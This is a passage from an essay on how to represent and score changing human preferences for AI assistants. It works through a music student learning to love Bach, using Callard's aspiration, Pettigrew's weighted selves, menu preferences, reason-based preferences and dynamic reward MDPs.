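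Another reply is that an unknown utility is just another uncertainty. The student can't imagine the 5, but she can ask how many people who took a similar course ended up loving the music. The earlier calculation used this approach, finding a trial worthwhile if she had more than a 43% chance of being someone who enjoys it. People have raised this kind of objection to *Transformative Experience* from the start. A blog post, *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), repeats a view its author first published in 2013, that people can decide rationally whether to try for a child. It quotes Paul and Kieran Healy, who call the choice "a leap of faith" and think that prospective parents who dismiss surveys of dissatisfied parents are rationalising. But their criticism is about ignoring evidence, and prospective parents could take the surveys seriously instead.

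The reply from uncertainty only partly solves the student's problem. She can use other people's experience to estimate how likely she is to end up scoring Bach at 5, but it gives her no reason to care about that score now, when her own is −1. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, raise the prior question of whether people facing such decisions have any preferences to base them on.

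### Choices that change the chooser

Paul was not the first to see the difficulty, as Oxford University Press (2021) notes on its blog. Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. The small decisions are those where someone has no reason to prefer either option, like taking one of several identical sweets from a bowl. The large ones she calls "opting", and they have four features:

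- The choice is likely to transform the person's beliefs and utilities, fairly abruptly.
- There is no way back, or only a prohibitively expensive one.
- The person knows both of these things, and believes she has a genuine choice between viable alternatives.
- The option she rejects stays with her, and she may go on measuring her life against it.

Her examples include Edward VIII giving up the throne for love and a gifted young person choosing between the concert piano and mathematics. The third feature separates opting from conversion. Converts also change their lives, but they typically feel they have no choice, and they come to see their old life as wrong. An outside observer may be unable to tell the two apart.

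Ullmann-Margalit had heard of evidence that people are more careless about decisions this big than about ordinary ones, though she didn't know how conclusive it was. She mainly doubts whether they could do better. A standard rational-choice explanation shows that an action was the best way to satisfy a person's desires, given her beliefs, but opting changes both her desires and her beliefs. In a later version of the essay, which Callard quotes, Ullmann-Margalit writes that the choice "straddles two discontinuous personalities with two different rationality bases". Judging the choice by either basis would be arbitrary. She doesn't conclude that people who opt are irrational, because a choice can be irrational only if there is also a rational way to make it.

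A note in that version, *Big Decisions* (2006), tells of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they had them. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had feared, and was happy. Before having the child he did not want the new preferences, but afterwards he approved of having them, so his answer to whether he chose well depends on when we ask him.

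A formal model of opting would need at least two utility functions, and transition probabilities that make the earlier preference state unreachable from the later one. It would also need a record of what the person believed about the choice, and a utility function that can depend on the option she turned down. An ordinary Markov decision process can include all of this if its state records rejected options, which it usually doesn't, but the model would still lack a rule for choosing.

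The student's ten evenings are not a case of opting, because she can stop after the first one and lose only 3 points. Deciding whether to leave her job for a conservatory would be much closer to opting. The difference affects how far the pessimism extends, because many aspirations consist of small steps that a person can reverse for a while. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, summarises Callard's reply to the picture of parenthood as walking off a cliff, which is that prospective parents usually spend time with children, fantasise and read before anyone says "let's go for it". This reply works better for music than for parenthood because a babysitter, unlike a parent, can go home, as Wolfson (2024) points out in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*.

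### Proleptic reasons

Callard's own account covers the whole process, not a single decision. A student in a music appreciation class listens to the assigned symphony partly because she wants a good grade, and she might also promise herself chocolate for finishing. The grade and the chocolate appeal to her now, and they make up what Callard calls the proximate face of her reason. The distal face is the value of music itself, which only the person she is trying to become can see properly. Callard insists that these are two faces of one proleptic reason.

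A student who only wants the grade would accept a way to get top marks without learning to appreciate anything, while the aspirant would refuse it. A model could predict this difference in behaviour.

Callard (2016) argues in *Proleptic Reasons* that such reasons are not "internal", meaning that a person could not reach them just by reasoning well from her current desires. If so, a method that extrapolates carefully from the student's present wants, as ideal-advisor theories do, may never lead to valuing Bach.

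The deeper problem is how anyone could give herself a new value. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the student's love of Bach follows from something she already valued, such as sophistication, she has only worked out the consequences of who she was. If it has no rational connection to her earlier values, it happened to her, and she can't take credit for it. Saying that she also chose her earlier values only moves the question back, and eventually there is no earlier self who could have chosen.

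Callard finds two requirements in the dilemma. The continuity requirement is that the standards for one self depend on the other. The novelty requirement is that the later self has some value that doesn't depend on the earlier self's values. These requirements contradict each other only if the earlier self sets the standards for the later one, as it does when someone makes a promise and then has to keep it. Callard instead treats the later self as the standard and the earlier self as an imperfect version of her.

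Her example is a beginner who pinches herself to stay awake at a concert. Pinching is normally a sign that someone doesn't appreciate the music. Here it makes sense as a response to the music only because the beginner is trying to become someone who can listen without pinching. The beginner's present desires cause the pinching, so the future doesn't have to cause the past. Her later appreciation determines whether the pinching was a good idea.

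Aspiring to something differs from having a vague goal. Someone who wants an entertaining evening may not know whether to have a party or a quiet dinner, but he knows why he should finish his work first. An aspirant who buys a bus pass to get to her music class can't fully explain why she is buying it, because she can't fully explain why she is taking the class. A designer can clarify a vague goal by asking questions, but an aspirant has to act before she can answer them.

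A model of Callard's account would have to cover a stretch of time. It would have to include the aspirant's current conception of what she is after, which guides her actions and changes because of them, and a later, better conception by which to judge those actions. It would also have to include her mentors, whose role shrinks as she improves, like that of someone teaching a child to ride a bicycle.

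A formal model would also need to represent failed aspirations, and Callard's account of these is thin. She began a doctorate in Classics in her early twenties, composed Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and now describes that career as brief and doomed. She writes that an aspiration can be fully justified only at the end, so it isn't clear which later self should judge one that someone abandons. She accepts that other people can at some point reasonably tell an aspirant to give up, but a model would have to specify when.

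### Objections from ordinary desire

According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, Callard makes a powerful case that we need these new concepts. Other reviewers think ordinary concepts will do. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, describes learning to enjoy running. At first he hated it, but he liked being outside, clearing his head and having a challenge. As running got easier, its unpleasantness stopped counting against it, and he noticed new things to like, such as feeling in control of his fatigue. He had enough reason to run at every stage, although his reasons changed.

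This is easy to put into numbers. If the student's curiosity and her respect for musical friends are worth c for each guided evening, she has enough reason to prefer that evening to pop when

−1 + c > 2

or when c is above 3. After the third evening she scores classical music at 5 and no longer needs the help. Katsafanas also denies that reasons which combine in odd ways need a special theory. A good athlete wants to win and wants opponents who might beat her, and neither desire alone explains whom she chooses to play. Nor is it unusual to understand one's own goals poorly. People who pick fights with friends often do.

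Wolfson objects that Callard's aspirants don't seem to want what they aspire to. They respect music, feel bad about not enjoying it and bribe themselves to sit through it. Wolfson offers two students as more believable examples. One has heard something that intrigued her, or noticed that other people get more out of music than she does, and takes a music class to find out more. The other has no interest in music and takes the class out of guilt or vanity. Both can explain what they are doing with reasons they already have. On Wolfson's reading, Callard keeps saying that aspirants partly grasp a value, but replaces that partial grasp with a placeholder for the full grasp they will have later.

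This convincingly explains why beginners turn up. A designer who wants to predict whether the student will come back tomorrow can use her curiosity and leave prolepsis out. But this doesn't refute Callard's claim about standards, because she already allows that ordinary desires may cause an aspirant's behaviour. If the student stops after the second evening because her curiosity has run out, she has satisfied it but missed what she came for. This gap is smaller for Wolfson's interested student, who already suspects that there is more to hear than she can hear now. A model could store that suspicion as a present fact about her and let practice improve it. That seems simpler than a reason with two faces, so it would be sensible to try it first.

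The system would still have to tell the interested student from the guilty one, and Thomason doubts that anyone can do this reliably. Callard distinguishes trying to like something from pretending to like it, but someone in her third week of yoga may not know whether she feels relaxed or is just telling herself so, and her friends may not know either. There is social pressure to want some things, such as kale, and not others, such as donuts. Looking back doesn't always settle the question. Thomason imagines someone who exercises early because no other time is free, starts waking up early anyway, and one day realises she is a morning person and likes it. Her values changed and she approves of the change, but she never aspired to it. A system that counted every change people later endorse as a successful aspiration would count hers.

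### Weighing one's selves

Pettigrew's proposal, from 2019, needs no new kind of reason. A person should choose by a weighted sum of the utilities of her selves, past, present and future. With only two selves, and weight w on the present one, the value of an option x is

V(x) = w · U_now(x) + (1 − w) · U_later(x)

The student can choose between ten evenings of classical music, with guidance on the first three, and ten evenings of pop. Each option gets a score under each taste, and each score covers all ten evenings.

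| | Ten evenings of classical | Ten evenings of pop |
|---|---|---|
| Starting taste | −10 | 20 |
| Trained taste | 50 | 10 |
| Weighted sum, both tastes counted | 50 − 60w | 10 + 10w |
| Weighted sum, only selves who will exist counted | 50 − 60w | 20 |

If both tastes count whatever she does, classical is better when 50 − 60w > 10 + 10w, or w < 4/7. But if she plays pop every evening, she will never acquire the trained taste. If only the tastes she will actually have count, ten evenings of pop are worth 20 whatever the weights, and classical is better only when w < 1/2.

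Whether the trained taste counts even if the person never acquires it can change the decision. At w = 0.55, classical scores 17, while pop scores 15.5 if the trained taste counts and 20 if it doesn't. Counting it seems odd, because pop then loses points for disappointing a listener who never exists. But leaving it out means that the two options are scored by different tastes, so an option can win by producing tastes that are easy to satisfy.

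The weighted sum can decide between options in cases where the later self's approval can't. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who has a great novel in mind. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that the finished book would disappoint her, and she would regret writing it. If she doesn't write it, she'll keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and regret not writing it. Her later self will disapprove of whatever she does. The man who feared becoming boring has the opposite problem if he would also have been content without children, because his later self would then approve of either choice.

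All of this depends on w, which can be chosen in several ways. The most obvious is to weight each taste by how long it lasts. On the classical plan, the starting taste lasts for three of the ten evenings, so w is 0.3 and the plan is worth 32. On the pop plan, it lasts for all ten, so w is 1 and the plan is worth 20. We got the same totals earlier by scoring each evening by the student's taste at the time, so this rule also favours changes that make her easier to please.

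Weighting future selves by how much they resemble the present one would guard against some of that. It would also count against the deepest aspirations, since those change people most. Letting the student set w herself would give her present self control over how much it counts, even though it sounds respectful. Pettigrew leaves people much freedom to choose the weights and doesn't derive a single correct set.

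The weights also depend on a shared scale. Doubling all the trained taste's scores doesn't change what the trained student would choose, even under uncertainty, but it raises the first threshold from 4/7 to 8/11, so at w = 0.6 she should now listen to Bach instead of pop. For the weights to mean anything, a designer needs a way to compare the strength of the two selves' preferences. The designer also needs an estimate of the later scores, which Paul said the student couldn't imagine.

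### The missing mathematics

Setting w to 0 makes only the later self's scores count. This doesn't fully capture Callard's view, because her aspirant can't look those scores up. She acts on a poor idea of them, which improves as she practises.

A post on an AI alignment forum proposed working out how to build an AI system that could aspire, and linked this to the problem of how an agent can reason about a more intelligent version of itself. The author hadn't yet read Callard's book. When a commenter asked how to make the idea mathematically precise, the author replied that working that out was the project. Nobody seems to have published a mathematical version of proleptic reasons since.

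Another commenter noticed a resemblance to the assistance game, where the assistant also has to learn its standard as it goes. The resemblance is incomplete because the human player already knows the standard. The student's teacher knows a lot about music, but neither of them knows what the student will come to love in it, and the evenings help determine that.

A first attempt might write gₜ for her grasp of the music on evening t and aₜ for what she does that evening:

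- she chooses aₜ using gₜ;
- her grasp changes to gₜ₊₁ = f(gₜ, aₜ);
- after the last evening T, her final grasp scores the whole course, U(a₁, …, a_T; g_T₊₁).

This meets the continuity requirement, because the final grasp is the standard for everything before it. It can also meet the novelty requirement, because the function f describes how practice changes her, and a change can be predictable without following rationally from what she valued before.

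Three evenings spent listening to a refrigerator would also fit the equations if the student came to delight in the hum, because the equations don't distinguish a better grasp of something from a mere change of taste. Callard can make that distinction because she holds that people can aspire only to what is in fact good. Thomason worries that this makes the goods too moral, and asks whether the band Motörhead could aspire to be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world. A designer who wants to avoid judging which goals are good might instead look for a sign of learning, such as whether the student can now hear differences between two performances that used to sound the same to her. This test would exclude some empty changes of taste, but probably not the refrigerator case, since a devoted listener could learn to tell refrigerators apart too.

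## Choosing a representation of the aspiration

A designer who writes gₜ for the student's grasp of music still has to decide what gₜ is. It could be a pair of scores, a ranking, a list of things the student listens for or a paragraph in her own words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that every representation of preferences is a compromise between expressiveness, structure and ease of computation. A list of comparisons between whole possible lives could express almost anything, but it would be enormous and would give little guidance about choices that weren't on it.

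"Preferentist" approaches treat preferences as basic. Their defenders have replies to all the main alternatives to a single utility function, and some of these replies are good.

### Sets of utility functions

The smallest change is to keep both of the student's tastes and rank one option above another only when the tastes agree. Given a set 𝒰 of utility functions,

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in 𝒰.

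Von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that completeness was a reasonable idealisation, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) note in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a theory that does not assume it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, then proved that preferences over gambles have a representation of this kind if they satisfy the other standard axioms and the prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite list of prizes does. McCarthy and colleagues found that the representation can fail to exist for some extremely large spaces of gambles, but few designers will need spaces that large.

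For the student, the set contains her starting taste and her trained taste.

| | Starting taste | Trained taste |
|---|---|---|
| Evening of classical | −1 | 5 |
| Evening of pop | 2 | 1 |
| Evening of pop, improved by 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Pop scores higher by one taste and classical by the other, so neither is at least as good as the other. This differs from indifference, where any small improvement to pop would make her prefer it to classical. Better speakers that add 0.5 to a pop evening by both tastes would make it better than ordinary pop but still incomparable with classical. The improvement would have to reach 4 for pop to be better than classical. A designer can test for this in a real person by adding a small bonus to one option and seeing whether it decides the choice.

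Even when such a set leaves the main question open, an assistant can use it to rule out some options. For example, an evening of adverts that scores −2 by the starting taste and 0 by the trained one is worse than either kind of music, so the assistant can reject it. Doubling the trained taste's scores could reverse the decision under Pettigrew's weighted sum, but it changes nothing here because we never compare one taste's scores with the other's.

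*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets the ranking as the comparisons on which a family of complete preference relations all agree, and mentions that some economic decision makers do consist of several agents. The student's two tastes fit this interpretation, except that one comes first and leads to the other. The set doesn't include that order, so a trained musician who is slowly losing her love of Bach would have the same set.

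The designer also has to write down the trained taste in full, which the student can't do, and decide which possible tastes belong in the set. Adding a function can remove comparisons but never add any. If the designer adds a taste that scores adverts at 9, the assistant can no longer rule adverts out.

A preferentist would point out that the student has to do something this evening. Adding the two functions together with positive weights gives a complete ranking that agrees with the set wherever the two tastes agree and settles everything else. This helps, but the weights again require a common scale, and the total no longer shows which choices were hard. A complete ranking can also make reasonable behaviour look like error. Suppose the student picks pop over classical on Monday, and classical over the improved pop on Tuesday. Improved pop is better than pop, so under a complete and transitive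 ranking one of these choices must be a mistake, but neither has to be if the student has two tastes that disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people's preferences are incomplete in this way.

### Preferences over menus

Someone who can't rank Bach against pop may still know that she wants to keep Bach available. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied preferences over menus, meaning sets of options from which a person will choose one later. The value of a menu A is

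V(A) = Σ p(θ) · max u(x, θ)

where p(θ) is the probability that she will have taste θ when she chooses, and the maximum runs over the options x in the menu. She picks the best option by whatever taste she turns out to have. If the student thinks her starting and trained tastes are equally likely, her menus come out like this:

| Menu | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Classical and pop | ½ × 2 + ½ × 5 | 3.5 |
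| Classical only | ½ × (−1) + ½ × 5 | 2 |
| Pop only | ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 | 1.5 |

If she were sure of her future taste, a menu would be worth as much as the best thing on it, so she would never strictly prefer having both kinds of music to having only the better kind. A strict preference for the larger menu therefore suggests that she is unsure what she will like. Such a preference also makes sense of some behaviour that looks foolish when judged one evening at a time, such as Bill's symphony subscription. Bill can want the option of hearing symphonies without being able to say what is good about them.

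*Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) illustrates the standard model with a diner who doesn't know whether she will feel like salad or steak. The diner only has to wait to find out, but the student's taste changes only if she practises, so her odds depend on what she does. If p is the chance of the trained taste, the full menu is worth 2 + 3p and pop alone is worth 2 − p, so access to classical music adds 4p, or 2 points at even odds. If she never listens, p is zero and access adds nothing. An assistant that kept p at one half would renew her subscription every year and never suggest that she listen to any classical music.

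*Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends Kreps's approach to repeated decisions. In one version, beliefs about future tastes are Markovian, so the probability of each taste tomorrow can depend on her taste today. A love of Bach could then persist once she had it. A designer would still have to add the effect of practice by making p depend on what she does. The result is a Markov decision process in which the state includes her taste and outcomes are scored by the taste she has at the time. Any change that makes her easier to please again raises the score.

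The odds are also hard to recover from her choices. Suppose the trained taste had a probability of only one quarter but scored classical at 10 and pop at 2, while the starting taste had a probability of three quarters and scored them at −⅔ and 4⁄3. All three menus would have the same values as before. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, says that earlier models generally fail to separate tastes from beliefs about them, and addresses this by observing how choices among menus vary with information. Ahn and Sarver instead combine the choice of a menu with the later choice from it. If the student correctly anticipates her future choices, these two choices together determine the odds and the relative strength of her tastes. Ahn and Sarver also work out how someone behaves when she completely overlooks a taste she later has, which is useful for aspirations that begin by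 accident.

Kreps's model also requires that a larger menu is never worse. But during the guided evenings, the student might prefer to have no pop in the house. Kanwal and Tran mention later economic models that use menus to represent temptation and commitment, and those would suit her better on such evenings.

Preferentists can mostly accept this, since a preference over menus is still a preference. They can say that the student's ranking was fixed all along and that we were asking her to rank the wrong objects. I see no need for a more complicated representation when someone is deciding whether to keep a subscription.

 

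An assistant that is supposed to help her acquire the taste needs some account of how the taste changes.

### Reasons that start to matter

Dietrich and List (2009), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, set out to describe changes of preference that come from experience rather than from new information. The fuller version of their theory, *Where do preferences come from?* (2010), starts from the properties of the options. At any time only some properties motivate a person, and these make up her motivational state M. She also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. If M(x) stands for the properties in M that option x has, then

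x ≽ y in state M if and only if M(x) ranks at least as high as M(y).

When a property starts or stops mattering to her, M changes, and her preferences change as a result. The weighing relation stays the same. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), Dietrich and List call the properties that matter to her her "motivating reasons".

Four properties are enough to reproduce the student's scores, if we give each one a weight and rank combinations by their totals.

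| Property | Weight | Which music has it | When it motivates her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catchy | 2 | Pop | Before and after training |
| Demanding | −1 | Classical | Before and after training |
| Rewards close listening | 6 | Classical | Only after training |
| Repetitive | −1 | Pop | Only after training |

Before the guided evenings, pop scores 2 and classical scores −1. Afterwards pop scores 2 − 1 = 1 and classical scores −1 + 6 = 5. With the model of musical skill, it was hard to explain why pop became less enjoyable, but here the explanation is simply that she has started to mind the repetition.

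This representation also separates knowing about a value from caring about it. On the first evening, the student could say that Bach rewards close listening, because her teacher had told her so. The property was on her list of facts but not yet in M. None of the other structures so far can record this difference, which is close to what Callard means by grasping a value only in part. Real students probably come to care about a property gradually, but in the basic model a property is either in M or not.

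The model makes testable predictions. For example, a film score that is catchy, rewards close listening and isn't repetitive should tie with pop at 2 before the training and reach 8 afterwards. One of Dietrich and List's axioms also implies that when new properties start to matter, her ranking of two options that have none of them stays the same. If guided listening changed how she ranked two catchy, unrepetitive songs that don't reward close listening, the designer would have to look for a missing property or give up the model.

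Dietrich and List leave it to psychology to explain what makes a property motivating. They mention attention, qualitative understanding, emotional response and simple awareness as candidates. A designer who wants to predict the effect of a guided evening has to choose among these and specify which situations lead to which motivational states.

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the theory "a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory", with some added flexibility. Schwarz likes multi-attribute utility theory, so this is only partly a complaint. The more serious objection is that we can't tell from someone's choices which property motivated them. If someone picks coffee in a red cup over tea in a blue one, "served in a red cup" predicts the choice as well as "tastes of coffee" does. Similarly, an assistant might conclude that the student has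 come to care about music by dead composers, and would then recommend a lot of bad music. Offering her a symphony by a living composer would expose the mistake, but there are always more properties to rule out.

A preferentist could try to explain the whole process as learning. The options would be uncertain prospects, and the student would have fixed preferences over more detailed outcomes that she gradually learned about. Dietrich and List answer that she would need to have given some probability to every relevant outcome in advance, including kinds of enjoyment she had never thought of. She would also never have a reason to bind herself against a future change of preference. Their example of someone with such a reason is an alcoholic who stays out of a bar because he knows that, once inside, he would find the wine attractive enough to prefer drinking it.

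Dietrich and List take another preferentist reply more seriously, which is that the student has fixed preferences over the options as she perceives them, and training changes her perception. The mathematics is the same on both readings, and they think the choice between them is partly a matter of taste. For an aspiration, though, the second reading awkwardly implies that the student ranked close listening far above catchiness before close listening had ever moved her. It seems more accurate to treat the weight of 6 as a disposition, a fact about what she would prefer if the property came to matter to her.

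The theory also has an explicit place for judgements about which changes are good. Dietrich and List allow a designer to restrict which properties should count and how a person should weigh them. A designer worried about the student learning to love a refrigerator could leave "hums steadily" off the list. Nothing in the equations justifies this omission, but other people can see it and object.

### Layers of preference

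On the first evening the student may already feel that she ought to be listening to Bach, even though she wants to hear pop. Kanwal and Tran represent this kind of conflict by dividing her preference state into four layers:

- Wants are immediate urges for comfort, pleasure or relief. Hers favour pop.
- Instrumental goals concern means to an end, such as finishing the guided evenings. People often keep such a goal and swap the actions that serve it.
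- Identity covers longer commitments and standards, such as being someone who listens seriously.
- Values are broad orientations such as security, achievement and benevolence, which tend to last.

Personality psychologists have a similar hierarchy built around strivings, which are ongoing pursuits that outlast any one project. Kanwal and Tran also keep the person's beliefs in a separate part of the state, so a change in what the student thinks about a concert doesn't have to count as a change in what she cares about.

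The word "value" is slightly confusing here, because an aspiration may change the top layer least. A student who comes to love Bach acquires a new value in Callard's sense, but she can still care about achievement and benevolence as much as before. In this model, her progress would mainly be a change in her wants and her identity.

A preferentist could give each layer a weight and add them up, and Kanwal and Tran themselves mention economic models that put identity directly into a utility function. Suppose the student's identity layer scores classical at 3 and pop at 0, her wants keep their starting scores, and the two count equally. Then the options tie:

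classical: ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1

pop: ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1

Two assistants could raise her total for classical to 3 in different ways. One teaches her to listen, and her want for classical rises from −1 to 3. The other keeps reminding her that cultured people like Bach, and the score in her identity layer rises from 3 to 7. The total may predict her choice in both cases, but it doesn't show that she enjoys the music in the first and forces herself through it in the second. This is a good reason to store the layers separately, even if a planner eventually adds them together.

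Keeping the layers separate doesn't determine which should have authority when they conflict. Someone's picture of who she ought to be can come from social pressure as easily as from reflection, so the identity layer shouldn't automatically have it, even though aspirations seem to belong there. A student taking the class out of guilt might have the same identity scores as one taking it out of curiosity.

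Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave much of the mathematics open. Each layer could be a utility function, a probability distribution over rankings, or a set of hidden variables that the assistant infers from behaviour and language. They use disagreement between layers to limit what an assistant may do, but they don't specify how the layers affect one another, which a designer would need to know to model how practice turns an ideal into a pleasure. If every layer is a utility function, the model amounts to a set of utility functions with useful labels.

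### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing preferences with richer, "thick" models of value. Philosophers call concepts such as beauty or honesty thick because they describe a thing as well as evaluating it, whereas a thin concept such as "better" only evaluates. A thick model of value has a structure that limits what can count as a value and shows how values relate to each other, much as a grammar limits what can count as a sentence without dictating what people say.

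A major objection to preferences is that a ranking mixes values with everything else that affects a choice, including impulse, addiction and social pressure. If someone puts career before relationships, the ranking is the same whether the cause is ambition or other people's expectations. Rankings also leave out reasons, so a system that relies on them can't distinguish moral progress from an arbitrary change of taste.

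Preferentists have long known about the first problem, and many would discard choices that people make while addicted or misinformed. Edelman and colleagues respond that somebody has to decide what counts as addiction or adequate information, and preferences alone don't settle that. Even deciding which comparisons to ask people about takes some idea of what they might value, since there are infinitely many. This seems right, but it doesn't show that preferences are useless once a designer has made those decisions.

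Developers of language models often write values down in plain language, but Edelman and colleagues think that free text has too little structure. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas. Given a profile that reads "wants to love classical music", one assistant might play symphonies all evening and another might recommend a course, and both would be consistent with the text. Text from a long conversation may also include ideas that came from the assistant. If the student's profile mentions late Beethoven, it may be because the assistant suggested him and she agreed.

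Edelman and colleagues set three requirements for a better representation. It should be harder to distort, so that a designer can tell a considered value from a fad or the effects of manipulation. It should deal better with shared values and norms, such as the customs of a concert hall or the trust within a string quartet. And it should carry over to new situations, so that what the student learned from Bach could help an assistant choose jazz for her.

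One candidate is the definition of values in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024). Drawing on the philosopher Charles Taylor, the paper defines values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion expresses something she cares about for its own sake. Edelman and colleagues call these values policies of attention, meaning what a person looks for when a choice matters to her.

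The trained student's policy for choosing an evening's music might be to look for:

- passages where a familiar theme comes back changed;
- details she missed the last time;
- performances that make her want to hear the piece again.

These are much more informative than a score of 5. They resemble the motivating properties in Dietrich and List's theory, except that only certain properties may count, and they come from an interview rather than from guesses based on behaviour. The interview helps with the problem of the dead composers, because she can say that she doesn't care whether the composer is alive.

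The restriction causes trouble for beginners, however. On the first evening, a beginner might honestly answer that she looks for pieces that count towards her grade and pieces her teacher likes. A strict filter would discard the grade as instrumental, and perhaps the teacher's preferences too. But on Callard's account, the grade is part of the reason an aspirant listens at all. A designer who used this representation for aspirations would have to keep such borrowed criteria, mark them as provisional and expect better ones to replace them.

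Klingefjord and colleagues do represent replacement. Their "moral graph" is a set of entries, each containing a context and two values, with the second value judged wiser than the first in that context. They tested the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, whom a chatbot interviewed about how an AI system should respond to three divisive requests, including one about abortion. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked among the wisest, although no one had named those people as experts.

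In the student's graph, an entry might lead from "music that lifts my mood straight away" to "music in which I keep hearing new things". Unlike the other structures, this records a judgement that one way of listening improves on another. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a value may count as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in an earlier one, or explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority. That might exclude a love of the refrigerator's hum, since it is hard to see what mistake it would correct. But the trial collected judgements from many people about shared questions at one time, and didn't follow anyone as their values changed. Participants' approval of the process is also weak evidence that the values they ranked highest were wiser.

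A preferentist can accept nearly all of this and treat each value as a feature in a utility function. The student's three criteria would each get a score and a weight, and the assistant could maximise the total. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a lot of merit in this reply but think it falls short. It assumes that people can always trade their values off against each other, and it makes the features look simpler than they are. Whether a recording contains details she missed last time depends on what she has already heard, so a recording that meets this criterion now could fail it later. A preferentist could include her listening history in the state, but the designer would still need a procedure for judging novelty.

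Their own proposal has three stages. First, separate procedures evaluate the options by each value. Another procedure then combines the results where possible, leaving some options unranked. Finally, a decision procedure chooses an action. For the student, this would keep "new details" and "catchy" separate until she or the assistant had to weigh them. A set of utility functions could represent whatever remained unresolved.

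Nobody has yet built a full assistant this way. In their comparison of approaches, Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Kanwal and Tran call the proposal largely descriptive because it lacks mechanisms for training or control, but they also leave the central functions of their own framework unspecified. Klingefjord and colleagues collected and reconciled values but left training a model on them to future work.

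### Comparing the representations

A combination of these structures seems best for the music student. Dietrich and List's properties give the clearest account of how her taste changes, and interviews like those of Klingefjord and colleagues could help identify them. Early on, when she can't say much about Bach, her choices among menus may be more informative than her answers. The designer can then use a set of utility functions to identify the plans that are worse by every taste under consideration. Layers are most useful when the designer suspects that the student is acting out of obligation.

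| Representation | Change | Partial understanding | Computation | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of utility functions | Poor: it contains both tastes but no path between them | Poor: it needs the trained taste in full | Good, but it leaves many options unranked | Small bonuses can reveal gaps, but a beginner can't supply the later scores |
| Preferences over menus | Partial: it allows for a new taste but takes the odds as given | Partial: she can want an option before she can say why | Good | Choices among menus help, but separating odds from strength of taste takes further evidence |
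| Reason-based preferences | Good, once the designer specifies what makes a property matter | Good: she can know about a property before it moves her | Good for short lists of properties with weights | Difficult from choices alone, because many properties fit the same choices |
| Four layers | Partial: the layers can change, but the rules are missing | Partial: her identity can favour music she doesn't yet enjoy | Possible only after the designer fills in the functions | Wants show up in behaviour more readily than the other layers do |
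| Thick models of value | Partial: a graph can record improvements but doesn't predict them | Partial: borrowed criteria need special treatment | Mostly undeveloped | Interviews work for values people already have, but remain untested for values they are still acquiring |

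## Choosing which of a person's changing preferences to serve

An assistant that can change the music student's tastes needs a rule for which taste to use when scoring its own help, however a designer represents those tastes. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model for comparing such rules and tried eight.

### A model in which actions can change preferences

The model is a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. For the student, its five parts are:

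- S, the states of the outside world. Here we only need to record how many evenings of classical music she has had, up to three.
- Θ, the preference states she could reach, which are her starting taste and her trained taste.
- A, the assistant's actions. Each evening it can put on classical music or do nothing, and if it does nothing she plays pop.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to a new state s′ and a new preference state θ′. The third evening of classical music always changes her taste, and nothing changes it back.
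- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each preference state.

Counting every classical evening as the assistant's action keeps the arithmetic simple, although a real student who had come to love Bach would play his music without help.

The assistant's actions can change θ, unlike in the assistance game. Adding θ to the state of an ordinary decision process would also allow this, but having a separate reward function for each θ makes it easier to ask how the student would score tonight's music if her taste were different. Carroll and colleagues take R_θ to be the reward function that the best available reward-learning method would infer for the person in her present condition, including the effects of any moods or false beliefs that the method can't separate out.

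A policy π is a rule for what the assistant does in each situation. Its expected utility by a single taste θ is

EU_θ(π) = E[ Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

where the sum runs over all the steps and the same θ scores every one of them. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy has a higher EU_θ. The student's ten evenings are normatively ambiguous, as we saw earlier, because no policy is optimal with respect to every θ in Θ. A designer then has to choose a function U(ξ) that gives a single score to a whole course of events ξ, including the changes of taste along the way.

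### Eight objectives

To write the eight candidates compactly, let R(t; θ) be the score of evening t under taste θ. The evenings run from 0 to H − 1, so θ₀ is the student's taste at the start and θ_H is her taste at the end. Let π₀ be the policy of doing nothing, and let P₀ denote probabilities when the assistant follows π₀ throughout.

| Objective | Formula | Ten evenings of classical | Ten evenings of pop | Best plan |
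|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ) | 32 | 20 | Classical |
| Final reward | Σ R(t; θ_H) | 50 | 20 | Classical |
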